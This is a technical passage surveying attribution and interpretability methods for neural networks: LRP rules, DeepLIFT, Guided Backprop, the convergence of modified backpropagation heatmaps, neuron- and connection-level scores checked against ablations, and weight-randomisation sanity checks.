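The z+ rule produces clean heatmaps because they contain no negative scores to cancel the positive ones. But the third input lowered the unit's output from 4 to 1, which its score of 0 doesn't show. Real images also contain evidence against a class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports that, in a test on handwritten digits, erasing pixels with negative scores raised the output.

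### When LRP equals gradient times input

Bach and colleagues presented LRP as different from methods based on derivatives, and it works even with activation functions that have none. In a ReLU network, however, the basic rule gives exactly gradient times input. To see why, suppose that every unit j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂S/∂aⱼ, where S is the logit. This is true at the output, where the relevance is S and the derivative is 1. One step of the basic rule then gives

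Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼ ∂S/∂aⱼ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ / zⱼ) ∂S/∂aⱼ

For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, which is also the ReLU's derivative. The last sum is therefore the chain rule for ∂S/∂aᵢ, and Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives gradient times input.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves that the epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input if every activation function is a ReLU, ε is small enough to neglect, and the denominator includes the bias. *Not Just a Black Box* gave an earlier proof covering other piecewise linear functions. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, but it also holds with biases. Biases do absorb relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output only if the network has none.

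The match fails for other activation functions. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio aⱼ/zⱼ becomes very large for inputs near 0, and in experiments the scores were concentrated on a few pixels.

On a ReLU network, epsilon-LRP has all the weaknesses of gradient times input. It assigns no relevance to zero-valued pixels, it misses saturated evidence, and its heatmap changes with the pixel encoding. Because the two methods are the same on such a network, their agreement about a failure does not confirm the explanation.

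### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a single ReLU with output max(0, x − 10) to show how badly biases can distort these scores. At x = 9.9, gradient times input gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but x gets a score of 10.1 because the method attributes the remaining −10 to the bias.

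DeepLIFT distributes differences from a baseline instead of raw values. It runs the network on the image and on the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation changed. At a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. With a baseline of 0, the ReLU above gets the ratio 0.1/10.1, and multiplying by the change in x gives a score of 0.1, which equals the change in output.

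DeepLIFT also handles saturation. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same score, but DeepLIFT computes it in a single backward pass.

The two methods agree closely in most of the networks that *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* tested. DeepLIFT broke down in a text network that multiplies activations together, where its scores no longer add up to the change in output. In a ReLU network without biases, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same scores as epsilon-LRP, so it improves on LRP only when the network has biases or the baseline isn't zero. When the output is the minimum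 of two inputs, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading and offer a second rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

### Rules that drop negative signals

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) bases its method, Excitation Backprop, on a model of human visual attention. The method defines relevance as a probability. A random walk starts at the output unit for a class and moves at each step to one of the current unit's inputs, with a probability proportional to the input's activation times its weight. It never follows a negative weight. A unit's score is the probability that the walk passes through it. The resulting formula is the z+ rule. Zhang and colleagues stop the walk at a hidden layer because the probabilities only make sense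 if activations are never negative, and subtracting the average image can make pixel values negative.

Deconvolution and Guided Backprop leave the weights alone and change what happens at each ReLU. Where the ordinary gradient goes by the sign of the ReLU's input on the forward pass, Deconvolution ignores the forward pass and lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Guided Backprop requires both:

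| ReLU's input on the forward pass | Signal arriving on the backward pass | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvolution and Guided Backprop began as ways to visualise a network's features, not to explain its classification errors. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used Deconvolution to find the pattern of pixels that had activated a chosen hidden unit. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backprop to visualise the features of networks without pooling layers. The methods' names don't fully specify the computation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested two versions of each method, one that changes every ReLU in the network and one that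 changes only those in the convolutional layers.

### Guided Backprop as image recovery

Guided Backprop produces crisp outlines where the plain gradient produces speckle, but the outlines barely depend on the class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, ran VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, starting the backward pass from the top logit and then from randomly chosen logits. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop and Deconvolution stayed almost the same across logits, while the plain gradient's heatmap changed greatly.

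Their explanation starts from a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one output layer. The convolutional layer applies small sets of weights, called filters, to each patch of the image. Random filters point in all directions, and the ReLU switches off those that point away from the patch. If we average the remaining filters, their differences cancel and the average points towards the patch. Guided Backprop computes very nearly this average, since it keeps only active filters and gives them only positive weights. With enough filters, its heatmap is approximately the input image. For 3 by 3 filters on a colour image, on the order of a thousand filters bring the error below 0.1.

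The plain gradient gives the active filters both positive and negative weights, so they cancel into noise. Deconvolution also produces noise in this network, because it keeps the inactive filters. If a max-pooling layer is added, which passes on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, Deconvolution recovers the image too, with some odd textures, because the largest value usually comes from an active filter.

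A network with random weights can produce a sharp heatmap even though it has learned nothing, so a sharp heatmap is no evidence that a network recognised what the heatmap shows. The theorem doesn't extend directly to trained networks, because their filters are far from random. The evidence for trained networks comes from experiments, such as the one with the tabby cat.

### Why positive weights erase the class

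The z+ rule is also class-insensitive, for a different reason. For a given image, each layer's rule is a matrix of non-negative numbers whose columns show how each unit divides its relevance. A backward pass through several layers multiplies these matrices together. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. The backward pass then produces the same pattern, apart from its overall scale, whatever relevance it starts with. The proof assumes that the matrices converge to a limit with no all-zero columns and no two orthogonal columns.

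For example, suppose a network has two units per layer and every layer uses the matrix [[0.6, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6]], so each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit below it and 40% to the other. Relevance for class A starts entirely on the first unit, and relevance for class B starts entirely on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
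| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

Each layer keeps only a fifth of the difference between the classes. After three layers the two heatmaps would look identical to a person, and after ten the difference is about one part in ten million. Every pair of relevance scores still adds up to 1 at each layer, so conserving relevance does not prevent this loss.

Negative entries can prevent this. Each column of the matrix [[1.2, −0.2], [−0.2, 1.2]] still adds up to 1, but the difference between the classes grows. After three layers, class A gives (1.872, −0.872) and class B gives (−0.872, 1.872).

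In a real classifier, the two backward passes differ only in where they start, so their heatmaps can differ by class only if that initial difference survives the repeated mixing. This would explain why Gu, Yang and Tresp found nearly identical heatmaps for different classes. They attributed the similarity to the way LRP treats ReLUs and pooling layers, but Sixt and colleagues reject that explanation. Convolutions slow the mixing because each unit passes relevance only to its neighbourhood. Mixing is faster where the grid is small, as in the last layers of ResNet-50, where a few 3 by 3 convolutions span the whole 7 by 7 grid.

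Sixt and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, passed these back, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every method that modifies the backward pass:

- the z+ rule, and with it Excitation Backprop and Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method built on the same rule
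- the alpha-beta rule with the usual α = 2 and β = 1
- PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by an estimate of the signal in the data
- Deconvolution, Guided Backprop, and RectGrad, which keeps only the largest signals

The z+ rule converged among the fastest, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisy. Only basic LRP and DeepLIFT did not converge. The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backprop and its relatives, because they drop signals according to their sign, which is not multiplication by a fixed matrix. For those methods, Sixt and colleagues rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues, and their own measurements agree with it.

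They also compared the heatmap for the true class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

DeepLIFT lets positive relevance turn into negative relevance and back as it passes through the weights. When Sixt and colleagues blocked only this exchange, DeepLIFT converged about as fast as the z+ rule, so negative relevance seems to be what carries information about the class through the network.

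Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may do little harm in some uses. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features predict the disease, and there is no second object in the image to confuse with the first. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because standard test images also tend to show a single object. Engineers have also applied the z+ rule to car-cabin cameras, where distinguishing between similar outputs matters more.

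### Mixed rules and contrastive maps

One common remedy is to use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a typical combination for a classifier of tissue images, with the epsilon rule in the final, fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The epsilon rule keeps negative relevance in the layer that separates the classes, while the alpha-beta rule limits noise in the heatmap as relevance passes through the earlier layers.

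Sixt and colleagues found that a mixed rule helps only partly. On VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the rule preserved differences in relevance through those layers, and convergence began at the convolutions. Changing the later layers made whole regions of the heatmap brighter or darker, but the fine detail inside each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the mixed rule did not stop the convergence across the image. The class-specific part of a mixed-rule heatmap is therefore probably about as coarse as a Grad-CAM map, although its sharp lines make it look more precise.

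The other remedy is to subtract a competing heatmap. Contrastive LRP, from Gu, Yang and Tresp, computes one heatmap for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, scales them to the same total, and subtracts the second from the first. Zhang and colleagues had already done something similar for Excitation Backprop. They reversed the signs of the weights into the chosen output unit to create, say, a "non-elephant" unit, and subtracted its map from the elephant map. Because the walk's probabilities depend linearly on the starting point, this takes only one backward pass from the difference. In a photograph with a zebra and an elephant, the plain map for "elephant" did not suppress the zebra, and the contrastive map picked out the elephant more clearly.

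Subtracting one class's map from another's keeps only the difference that remains between them. In the two-unit example, subtracting the class B map from the class A map after three layers leaves (0.008, −0.008). This is less than 2% of either map, although it looks decisive when rescaled to full brightness. Sixt and colleagues accept that contrastive Excitation Backprop is more sensitive to the class. They argue that the underlying convergence continues, and that the maps would become class-insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

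### Are these maps scores at all?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend these methods by arguing that the heatmaps show the input information the network used and should not be read as scores. They prove that Guided Backprop, RectGrad and the z+ rule all filter out signals in a way that makes the result more like the input, at least in networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They assume only that the weights are equally likely to point in any direction, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed a Gaussian distribution. A second theorem, for deeper networks, shows that if the backward signal already resembles the activations at one layer, it will tend to resemble the input more closely at lower layers.

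On VGG-16, the cosine similarity between heatmap and image rose with the number of filtered layers, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this gap to information that the trained network discards. With trained weights, the heatmap of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it, because the background did not activate units in the higher layers. This counts in favour of the maps because it means that training has some effect on them, but it does not show that the effect depends on the class.

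They also tried to distinguish their account from that of Sixt and colleagues. They reasoned that if the maps ignore the later layers, no change to those layers should affect the maps. Replacing the weights with random ones left the maps largely intact, but much of the content disappeared when they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the input units in a fully connected layer. This test is less decisive than it sounds, because deleting nearly all the connections can also violate the conditions of the rank-one theorem, which excludes empty and orthogonal columns. Their account does have the advantage of covering both Guided Backprop and the z+ rule.

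Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to two errors in which VGG-16 had labelled a loupe as a tub and sunglasses as a CD player. They started backward passes from the activations of successive layers and compared the pictures. In the first case, colour and background faded, and a drain-like shape and a human figure came to dominate. In the second, the earpieces of the sunglasses and a prominent button stood out. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers judged them by eye. A pass that starts from a hidden layer's activations also does not depend on any class, so it would produce the same picture for "loupe" as for "tub".

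A more measurable use of the heatmap is to feed it back into the network as an input image. Zheng and colleagues did this with Guided Backprop on an 18-layer network that classified 92.47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and measured how much the evidence for the original decision changed. The images fell into two groups, and the network was right more often in the group whose heatmaps were enough to reproduce the decision. This could help flag doubtful predictions, but it doesn't identify what went wrong with them.

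If the reinterpretation is right, much of the criticism holds. Zheng and colleagues say that negative values in these maps carry the same kind of input information as positive ones. If so, a clinician who reads a blue region as evidence against a diagnosis would be misreading it.

### Transformers

LRP's rules assume layers that multiply activations by fixed weights, and vision transformers break that assumption. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers compare the tokens with one another and use a softmax to turn the results into attention weights. These weights determine how much of each token's content, called its value, flows to the other tokens. The network therefore multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the image.

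Conservation fails when a transformer multiplies an attention weight by a value. Suppose the output is y = a × v, where the attention weight a is 0.5 and the value v is 4, so y = 2. Gradient times input assigns a relevance of 2 to a and 2 to v, for a total of 4, which is twice the output's relevance. Transformers also normalise each token by its own mean and variance, which makes each normalised feature depend on all the token's features and causes a similar problem.

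*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. One holds the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at their values for this image and passes relevance only through the token contents. In the example, v then receives all 2. The other, AttnLRP (2024), also passes relevance back through the softmax and the comparison of tokens that produced the attention weights. If a network overlooked a pedestrian because it attended to a lamp post, a method with the attention weights fixed can show that the lamp post's patch supplied the content, but not which features made the network attend to it.

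*Playing the Network Backward* takes the fixed-attention approach. It recasts the backward pass as a game in which two players route relevance through positive and negative weights, and proves that gradients and the alpha-beta family correspond to particular ways of playing. Changing the players' strategies produces new rules. One lowers a "temperature" to concentrate relevance on the strongest routes, and another avoids units whose activations are sensitive to input noise. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, a modified alpha-beta rule concentrated its scores on the labelled object better than every other method in the comparison, including some designed for transformers. In one configuration, replacing the special treatment of attention with ordinary gradients lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624.

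The framework also provides a new way to study convergence, because it can compare the routes that relevance took through the network as well as the final heatmaps. These routes differed between trained and randomised networks even where the heatmaps looked alike, which suggests that some information about the network is preserved in the backward pass and lost only when the scores reach the pixels.

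DAVE, another 2026 method, also holds attention fixed. It averages heatmaps over transformed copies of the image to remove a grid pattern left by the transformer's square patches. *Playing the Network Backward* removes the same pattern by adding such averaging to its own rules. A cleaner heatmap, like a high localisation score, is evidence only of plausibility.

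## Scores for neurons, channels and connections

A backward pass can stop at a hidden layer and score the units there instead of the pixels. In a convolutional layer, engineers usually add up the scores over a channel's grid to get one number per channel. The network has the same channels for every image, so an engineer studying errors can compare one channel's score across hundreds of misclassified photographs, which is hard to do with pixels. The engineer can also switch the channel off and rerun the network to check whether the score was right.

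### Stopping at a hidden layer

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) splits a network at a chosen layer by writing it as F(x) = G(H(x)). H computes the layer's activations from the image, and G computes the output from those activations. Any method that scores a network's inputs can then score the inputs of G. The simplest such method is gradient times activation, which gives unit j the score hⱼ × ∂G/∂hⱼ, where hⱼ is the unit's activation.

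LRP needs no change to score hidden neurons, because it computes relevance for every hidden layer on its way to the pixels. In a ReLU network, its basic rule gives exactly gradient times activation at each hidden layer, since the proof for pixels works one layer at a time. The rules that give different classes similar scores do less harm at a late hidden layer, because the relevance has passed through fewer layers. This is one reason to group errors by hidden relevance instead of by heatmap.

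Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues published in 2023, produces a separate heatmap for each channel in a chosen layer. It runs LRP back to that layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero and continues the pass to the pixels. LRP divides relevance in fixed proportions for a given image, so the channel heatmaps add up to the ordinary one. In the cyclist example, the ordinary heatmap covers both the wheels and the person, and the separate maps would show which channel accounts for which part. To suggest what a channel responds to, the method displays other images in which that channel had high relevance. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) groups it with methods that pick out single concepts, as opposed to methods that trace how the network combines concepts from layer to layer.

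### Estimating an ablation without doing it

The direct way to score a unit is to ablate it, but this takes a forward pass for every unit, and a large network has tens of thousands of channels. Attribution patching estimates all the changes together. If M is the output, a is a unit's activation and a* is the replacement, then

M(a*) − M(a) ≈ (a* − a) × ∂M/∂a

The replacement can be zero, an average, or the unit's activation on another input. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that in the last case the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. The exact measurement in that case is called activation patching.

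If a* is zero, the estimate becomes −a × ∂M/∂a, which is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. In a ReLU network, gradient times activation, LRP's basic rule and attribution patching to zero are therefore the same calculation, apart from the sign. Other LRP rules give different estimates. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies a version that treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants. Both papers are about language models.

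Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly as the activation moves from a to a*, so it is inaccurate when the output curves between them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of this curvature in language models to the layers after the unit. The curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the unit's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. One attention head in GPT-2 had the 7th largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. Adding a second-order term in five small steps reduced the error for GPT-2's five most influential heads from 18% to 3% on one task.

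That correction should suit vision transformers, whose activation functions are usually smooth. It is much less promising for ReLU networks, whose logits are piecewise linear. Their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction adds nothing, even though the kinks between the linear pieces can cause large errors.

### Two units that do the same job

A small example shows how badly a one-unit score can fail. Suppose that two channels detect the same evidence and the output is

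f = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

The sum a + b is 2, well above the limit of 1, so small changes to a or b don't affect the output and both gradients are 0. Ablating either unit alone leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. Gradients and single-unit ablation therefore both give each unit a score of 0, even though ablating both units together drops the output from 1 to 0.

Exact ablation therefore fails here, as the gradient does, so a better estimate of single ablations would not help. Integrated Gradients does better because it starts from a point where neither unit is active. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each unit is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. Each unit therefore scores the average slope, 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output.

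Conductance extends this idea to hidden units while keeping the baseline in the pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define it as the flow of Integrated Gradients attribution through a unit. As the image fades in from the baseline, with α running from 0 to 1, each hidden activation changes too, and

conductance of unit j = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that this equals Integrated Gradients computed at the hidden layer, along the path the hidden activations follow. Internal influence, a related score, averages the derivative ∂G/∂hⱼ over the fade but does not multiply it by the unit's change.

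The hidden path is usually not straight, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose that a and b both rise from 0 to 1, but a responds to faint images and rises in the first half of the fade, while b rises in the second half. The output has already reached its limit by the time b starts to rise.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 |
| Ablating one unit at a time | 0 | 0 |
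| Integrated Gradients, straight path from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Internal influence, a rising first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conductance, a rising first | 1 | 0 |

Conductance assigns all the credit to a, although b alone would have kept the output at 1. Its scores still add up correctly, so the usual check would not reveal this.

*Neuron Shapley*, a 2020 paper by Ghorbani and Zou, accounts for interactions by averaging what a unit adds to different sets of other units. In the example, removing *a* before *b* changes nothing and removing it after *b* lowers the output by 1, so *a* scores 0.5. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, effectively destroyed its accuracy.

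### Checking the scores by ablation: COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested how well unit scores predict the effect of ablating many units together. Their own method, COAR, learns the scores from ablations:

1. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of the network's components by setting their weights to zero.
2. Record the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.
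3. Repeat this 50,000 to 200,000 times, depending on the network.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded value from the list of components left on. Each component's coefficient is its score.

COAR can detect redundancy because it often ablates both copies of a redundant pair. In the example above, if all four combinations of a and b occur equally often, the output averages 1 when a is on and 0.5 when a is off, so the regression assigns a score of 0.5 to a.

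The test measured the correlation between predicted and actual outputs under new random ablations, averaged over images. The networks were a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, split into 82,944 rows of weights. On ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, COAR reached a correlation of 0.65. The next best method, which ablates each filter separately and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. A gradient estimate of those separate effects, the weight-based counterpart of attribution patching, did worse. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations on all three networks.

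COAR had a clear advantage because it learned from 100,000 ablated runs on ResNet-50, using the same kind of ablation as the test. Conductance compares an image with a baseline image and isn't defined in terms of deleting 1,136 filters at once. Its low correlation doesn't prove that it is bad at measuring what it was designed to measure, but engineers should not use it to decide which filters to remove. The result for separate ablations is more worrying, because those scores were exact for each filter and still predicted joint effects poorly.

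Shah and colleagues also used COAR to correct errors. ResNet-50 had labelled a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and switching off three filters corrected the label. They could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in accuracy. The images whose outputs changed most after the pen edit also contained pen-like objects, which suggests that the three filters are related to pens. Still, a search through 22,720 filters may find a few that change a close decision without identifying what is wrong with the network.

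### NeurFlow's comparison of methods

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared scores with ablations on a smaller scale, looking at how units in one layer affect a single unit in a later layer. They cut ImageNet images into patches and took the 50 that most strongly activated the target unit. They then removed units from the earlier layer and found the target's top 50 patches again. They counted the removed units as more important when the two sets shared fewer patches.

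Their score was Integrated Gradients from the earlier unit to the target, summed over the 50 patches. On ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, the correlation between the score's absolute value and the measured effect of removing one unit was above 0.6 in every layer tested and almost perfect in several ResNet-50 layers. The correlation fell as they removed larger groups of up to 50 units, as one would expect if some units are redundant.

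On average over group sizes in the last ten layers, Integrated Gradients correlated better with the measurements than LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over random points between baselines and the input, did about as well as Integrated Gradients. Knockoff, a statistical method, did poorly.

Integrated Gradients did well in NeurFlow's test, while conductance, which builds on it, did badly in COAR's, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. NeurFlow's target was a nearby unit, and its test patches activated that unit strongly, so there were fewer layers in between to make the response nonlinear. COAR's target was the final decision on ordinary images. NeurFlow's correlations are therefore evidence about short links inside a network, not about why it chose a class.

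### Connections, and the choice of replacement

Attribution patching can also score a connection, by estimating the effect of changing one unit's contribution to another. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, checked such scores against exhaustive measurements in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates motion. The model has 604 classes of connection between cell types, and Dhawan ablated each class separately in ten trained versions of the model, replacing its signal with zero, an average from other film clips, or the signal from a different movement.

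Scores built for zero ablation had a rank correlation of about 0.89 with the effects of zero ablation, but only 0.13 with the effects of replacement by an average. Scores built for replacement by an average had a correlation of 0.87 with its effects. The top of the ranking was more stable than the rest, but even the best scores placed only about 13 of the 20 most important connections in their own top 20. Integrated Gradients predicted effect sizes less accurately than the simpler first-order estimate, although NeurFlow might lead one to expect the opposite.

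A channel's score can depend heavily on the value used to replace its activation. Suppose a channel's activation, a, is always close to its average of 5, and a logit equals 10a − 48. On an image where a = 5.1, replacing a with zero lowers the logit by 51, while replacing it with the average lowers it by 1. The drop of 51 mostly reflects a constant that every image shares, so an engineer who wants to find out what was unusual about a failing image will generally want to use the average.

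Dhawan's results also show that the connections ranked most important do not necessarily form a working mechanism on their own. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, zeroed the rest, and measured how many the model needed to reproduce its motion estimates on six of eight clips. The median was 320 of 604 even when the ranking came from exact single ablations, and all 604 when it came from first-order scores.

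Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, found similar problems in two larger vision networks, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and the image-and-text model OpenCLIP. They looked for the smallest set of connections that still recognised a class when all other connections carried signals from a version of the image with the object painted out. Their method, which tests connections by actual patching, kept accuracy nearly perfect on ViT-B with fewer than 10% of the connections. First-order scores did little better than removing connections at random, and a version based on Integrated Gradients needed about ten times as many connections as actual patching for similar accuracy.

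Repeating the search with different images of the same class gave sets that shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy in the network. This is plausible because redundancy arises easily, but an unstable search would produce much the same result. They also searched only with images that the network had classified correctly, so the resulting set describes how the network succeeds on a class. An engineer would have to check separately whether the network behaves differently on the images it misclassifies.

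The accuracy of these estimates varies in other networks. In the image generator FLUX, *DifFRACT* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.68 between predicted and measured effects in the part that processes the image, but some pairs of features with similar predicted effects had measured effects that differed tenfold or more. Wulff and Cangelosi altered the written instructions given to two camera-based robot controllers and compared attribution patching with activation patching layer by layer. The correlation was 0.95 for one controller, GR00T N1.7, and 0.09 for the other, π0.5. When they reversed directions such as "left" in π0.5's instructions, attribution patching estimated effects near zero for several layers whose measured effects were strongly negative. There seems to be no way to know in advance whether the estimates will be accurate for a given network, so it makes sense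 to check them against a sample of true ablations before trusting them.

### Reading the weights alone

An older approach to vision circuits uses only the weights. In a series of articles that began in 2020, Cammarata and colleagues explained units in convolutional networks through the earlier units most strongly connected to them. For instance, large positive weights from wheel and window detectors to a car detector suggest that the network detects cars by combining these parts.

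A network's weights are the same for every image, so ranking connections by weight can describe what the network is able to do but can't explain why it recognised one cyclist and missed the next. For example, a connection with a weight of 3 contributes 6 when the earlier unit's activation is 2 and nothing when the activation is 0, but its rank is the same in both cases.

Cao and colleagues compared weights with Integrated Gradients by removing either the 16 earlier units with the largest weights into a target or the 16 with the highest Integrated Gradients scores. Across 100 targets, removing the units chosen by Integrated Gradients left fewer of the target's original top patches in place. The difference averaged 8.2 percentage points on ResNet-50, or about four patches out of 50, but only 1.3 points on GoogLeNet, or less than one patch. Weights alone can therefore come quite close to Integrated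 Gradients between adjacent layers. They can't be used this way across several layers, because no single weight connects the two units.

### From an important unit to a reason

Even a perfectly accurate score only identifies a unit, and an engineer still has to work out what the unit was doing. Many units respond to several unrelated things. If a channel responds to both flower petals and pink cloth, its high score on a misclassified image could come from either. Cao and colleagues deal with this by sorting a target unit's top patches into clusters and scoring the earlier units' contributions to each cluster separately.

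They applied the approach to photographs that ResNet-50 had wrongly labelled "bee". In a late layer they found three groups of channels, which they interpreted as pink petals, green background and the bee itself. Most of the wrongly labelled photographs strongly activated the petal and background groups. Switching off those channels changed the label, and switching off random channels made almost no difference. To check the interpretations, they switched off a group and looked at the images whose "bee" logit fell most, which contained the expected features.

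This is one of the better explanations of an error to come from internal scores, because ablation supports both the importance of the channels and their labels. The labels are still inferred from the patches that activate each unit most strongly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a unit's top 50 patches may not represent its weaker responses, and a photograph that the network gets wrong may well produce a weaker response.

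Even a correct label for what a neuron responds to may not identify the cause of a failure. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found 36 neurons in an image-reconstructing vision transformer that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise common in radar images. Restoring these neurons to the values they had on the clean image did not improve the reconstruction of the noisy one.

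The ablations used as the standard of truth can themselves mislead. Shah and colleagues stress that setting weights to zero does not remove a component. It puts later layers into states that did not occur in training, which alone may change the output. The rest of the network may also compensate by passing the signal along other routes. Replacing activations with those from a natural-looking image, as Żukowska and colleagues did, avoids the most unusual states but restricts what the test can find. Their edited images keep the original background, so connections that carry only background information show no difference and are left out of the result. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they wanted to know how the network recognises objects. But it could exclude the connections that make a network mistake flowers for bees.

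## Tests that randomise the network's weights or labels

Everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights. If a method gives nearly the same heatmap for a photograph after those weights are replaced with random numbers, the heatmap can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, based two tests on this reasoning. One randomises the weights of a trained network, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels, so that nothing connects an image with its label. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where a heatmap that stays the same under the random diagnoses doesn't explain how a scan relates to its real diagnosis.

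### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3 on ImageNet, and a small convolutional network and a fully connected one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). In the cascading version of the weight test, they randomised Inception's 17 blocks one after another, from the logits down towards the pixels, and computed a new heatmap after each. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

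They compared the new heatmaps with the originals using three measures. Rank correlation, computed for both signed scores and absolute values, shows whether two maps put the pixels in the same order. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

For the label test, the smaller networks were trained until each gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images, which it could do only by memorising the labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing.

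| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected regions |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, object's outline remained | Signs changed, object's outline remained |
| Guided Backprop | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit kept positive scores |

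Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, changed as little as Guided Backprop did when the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests and that the two guided methods fail.

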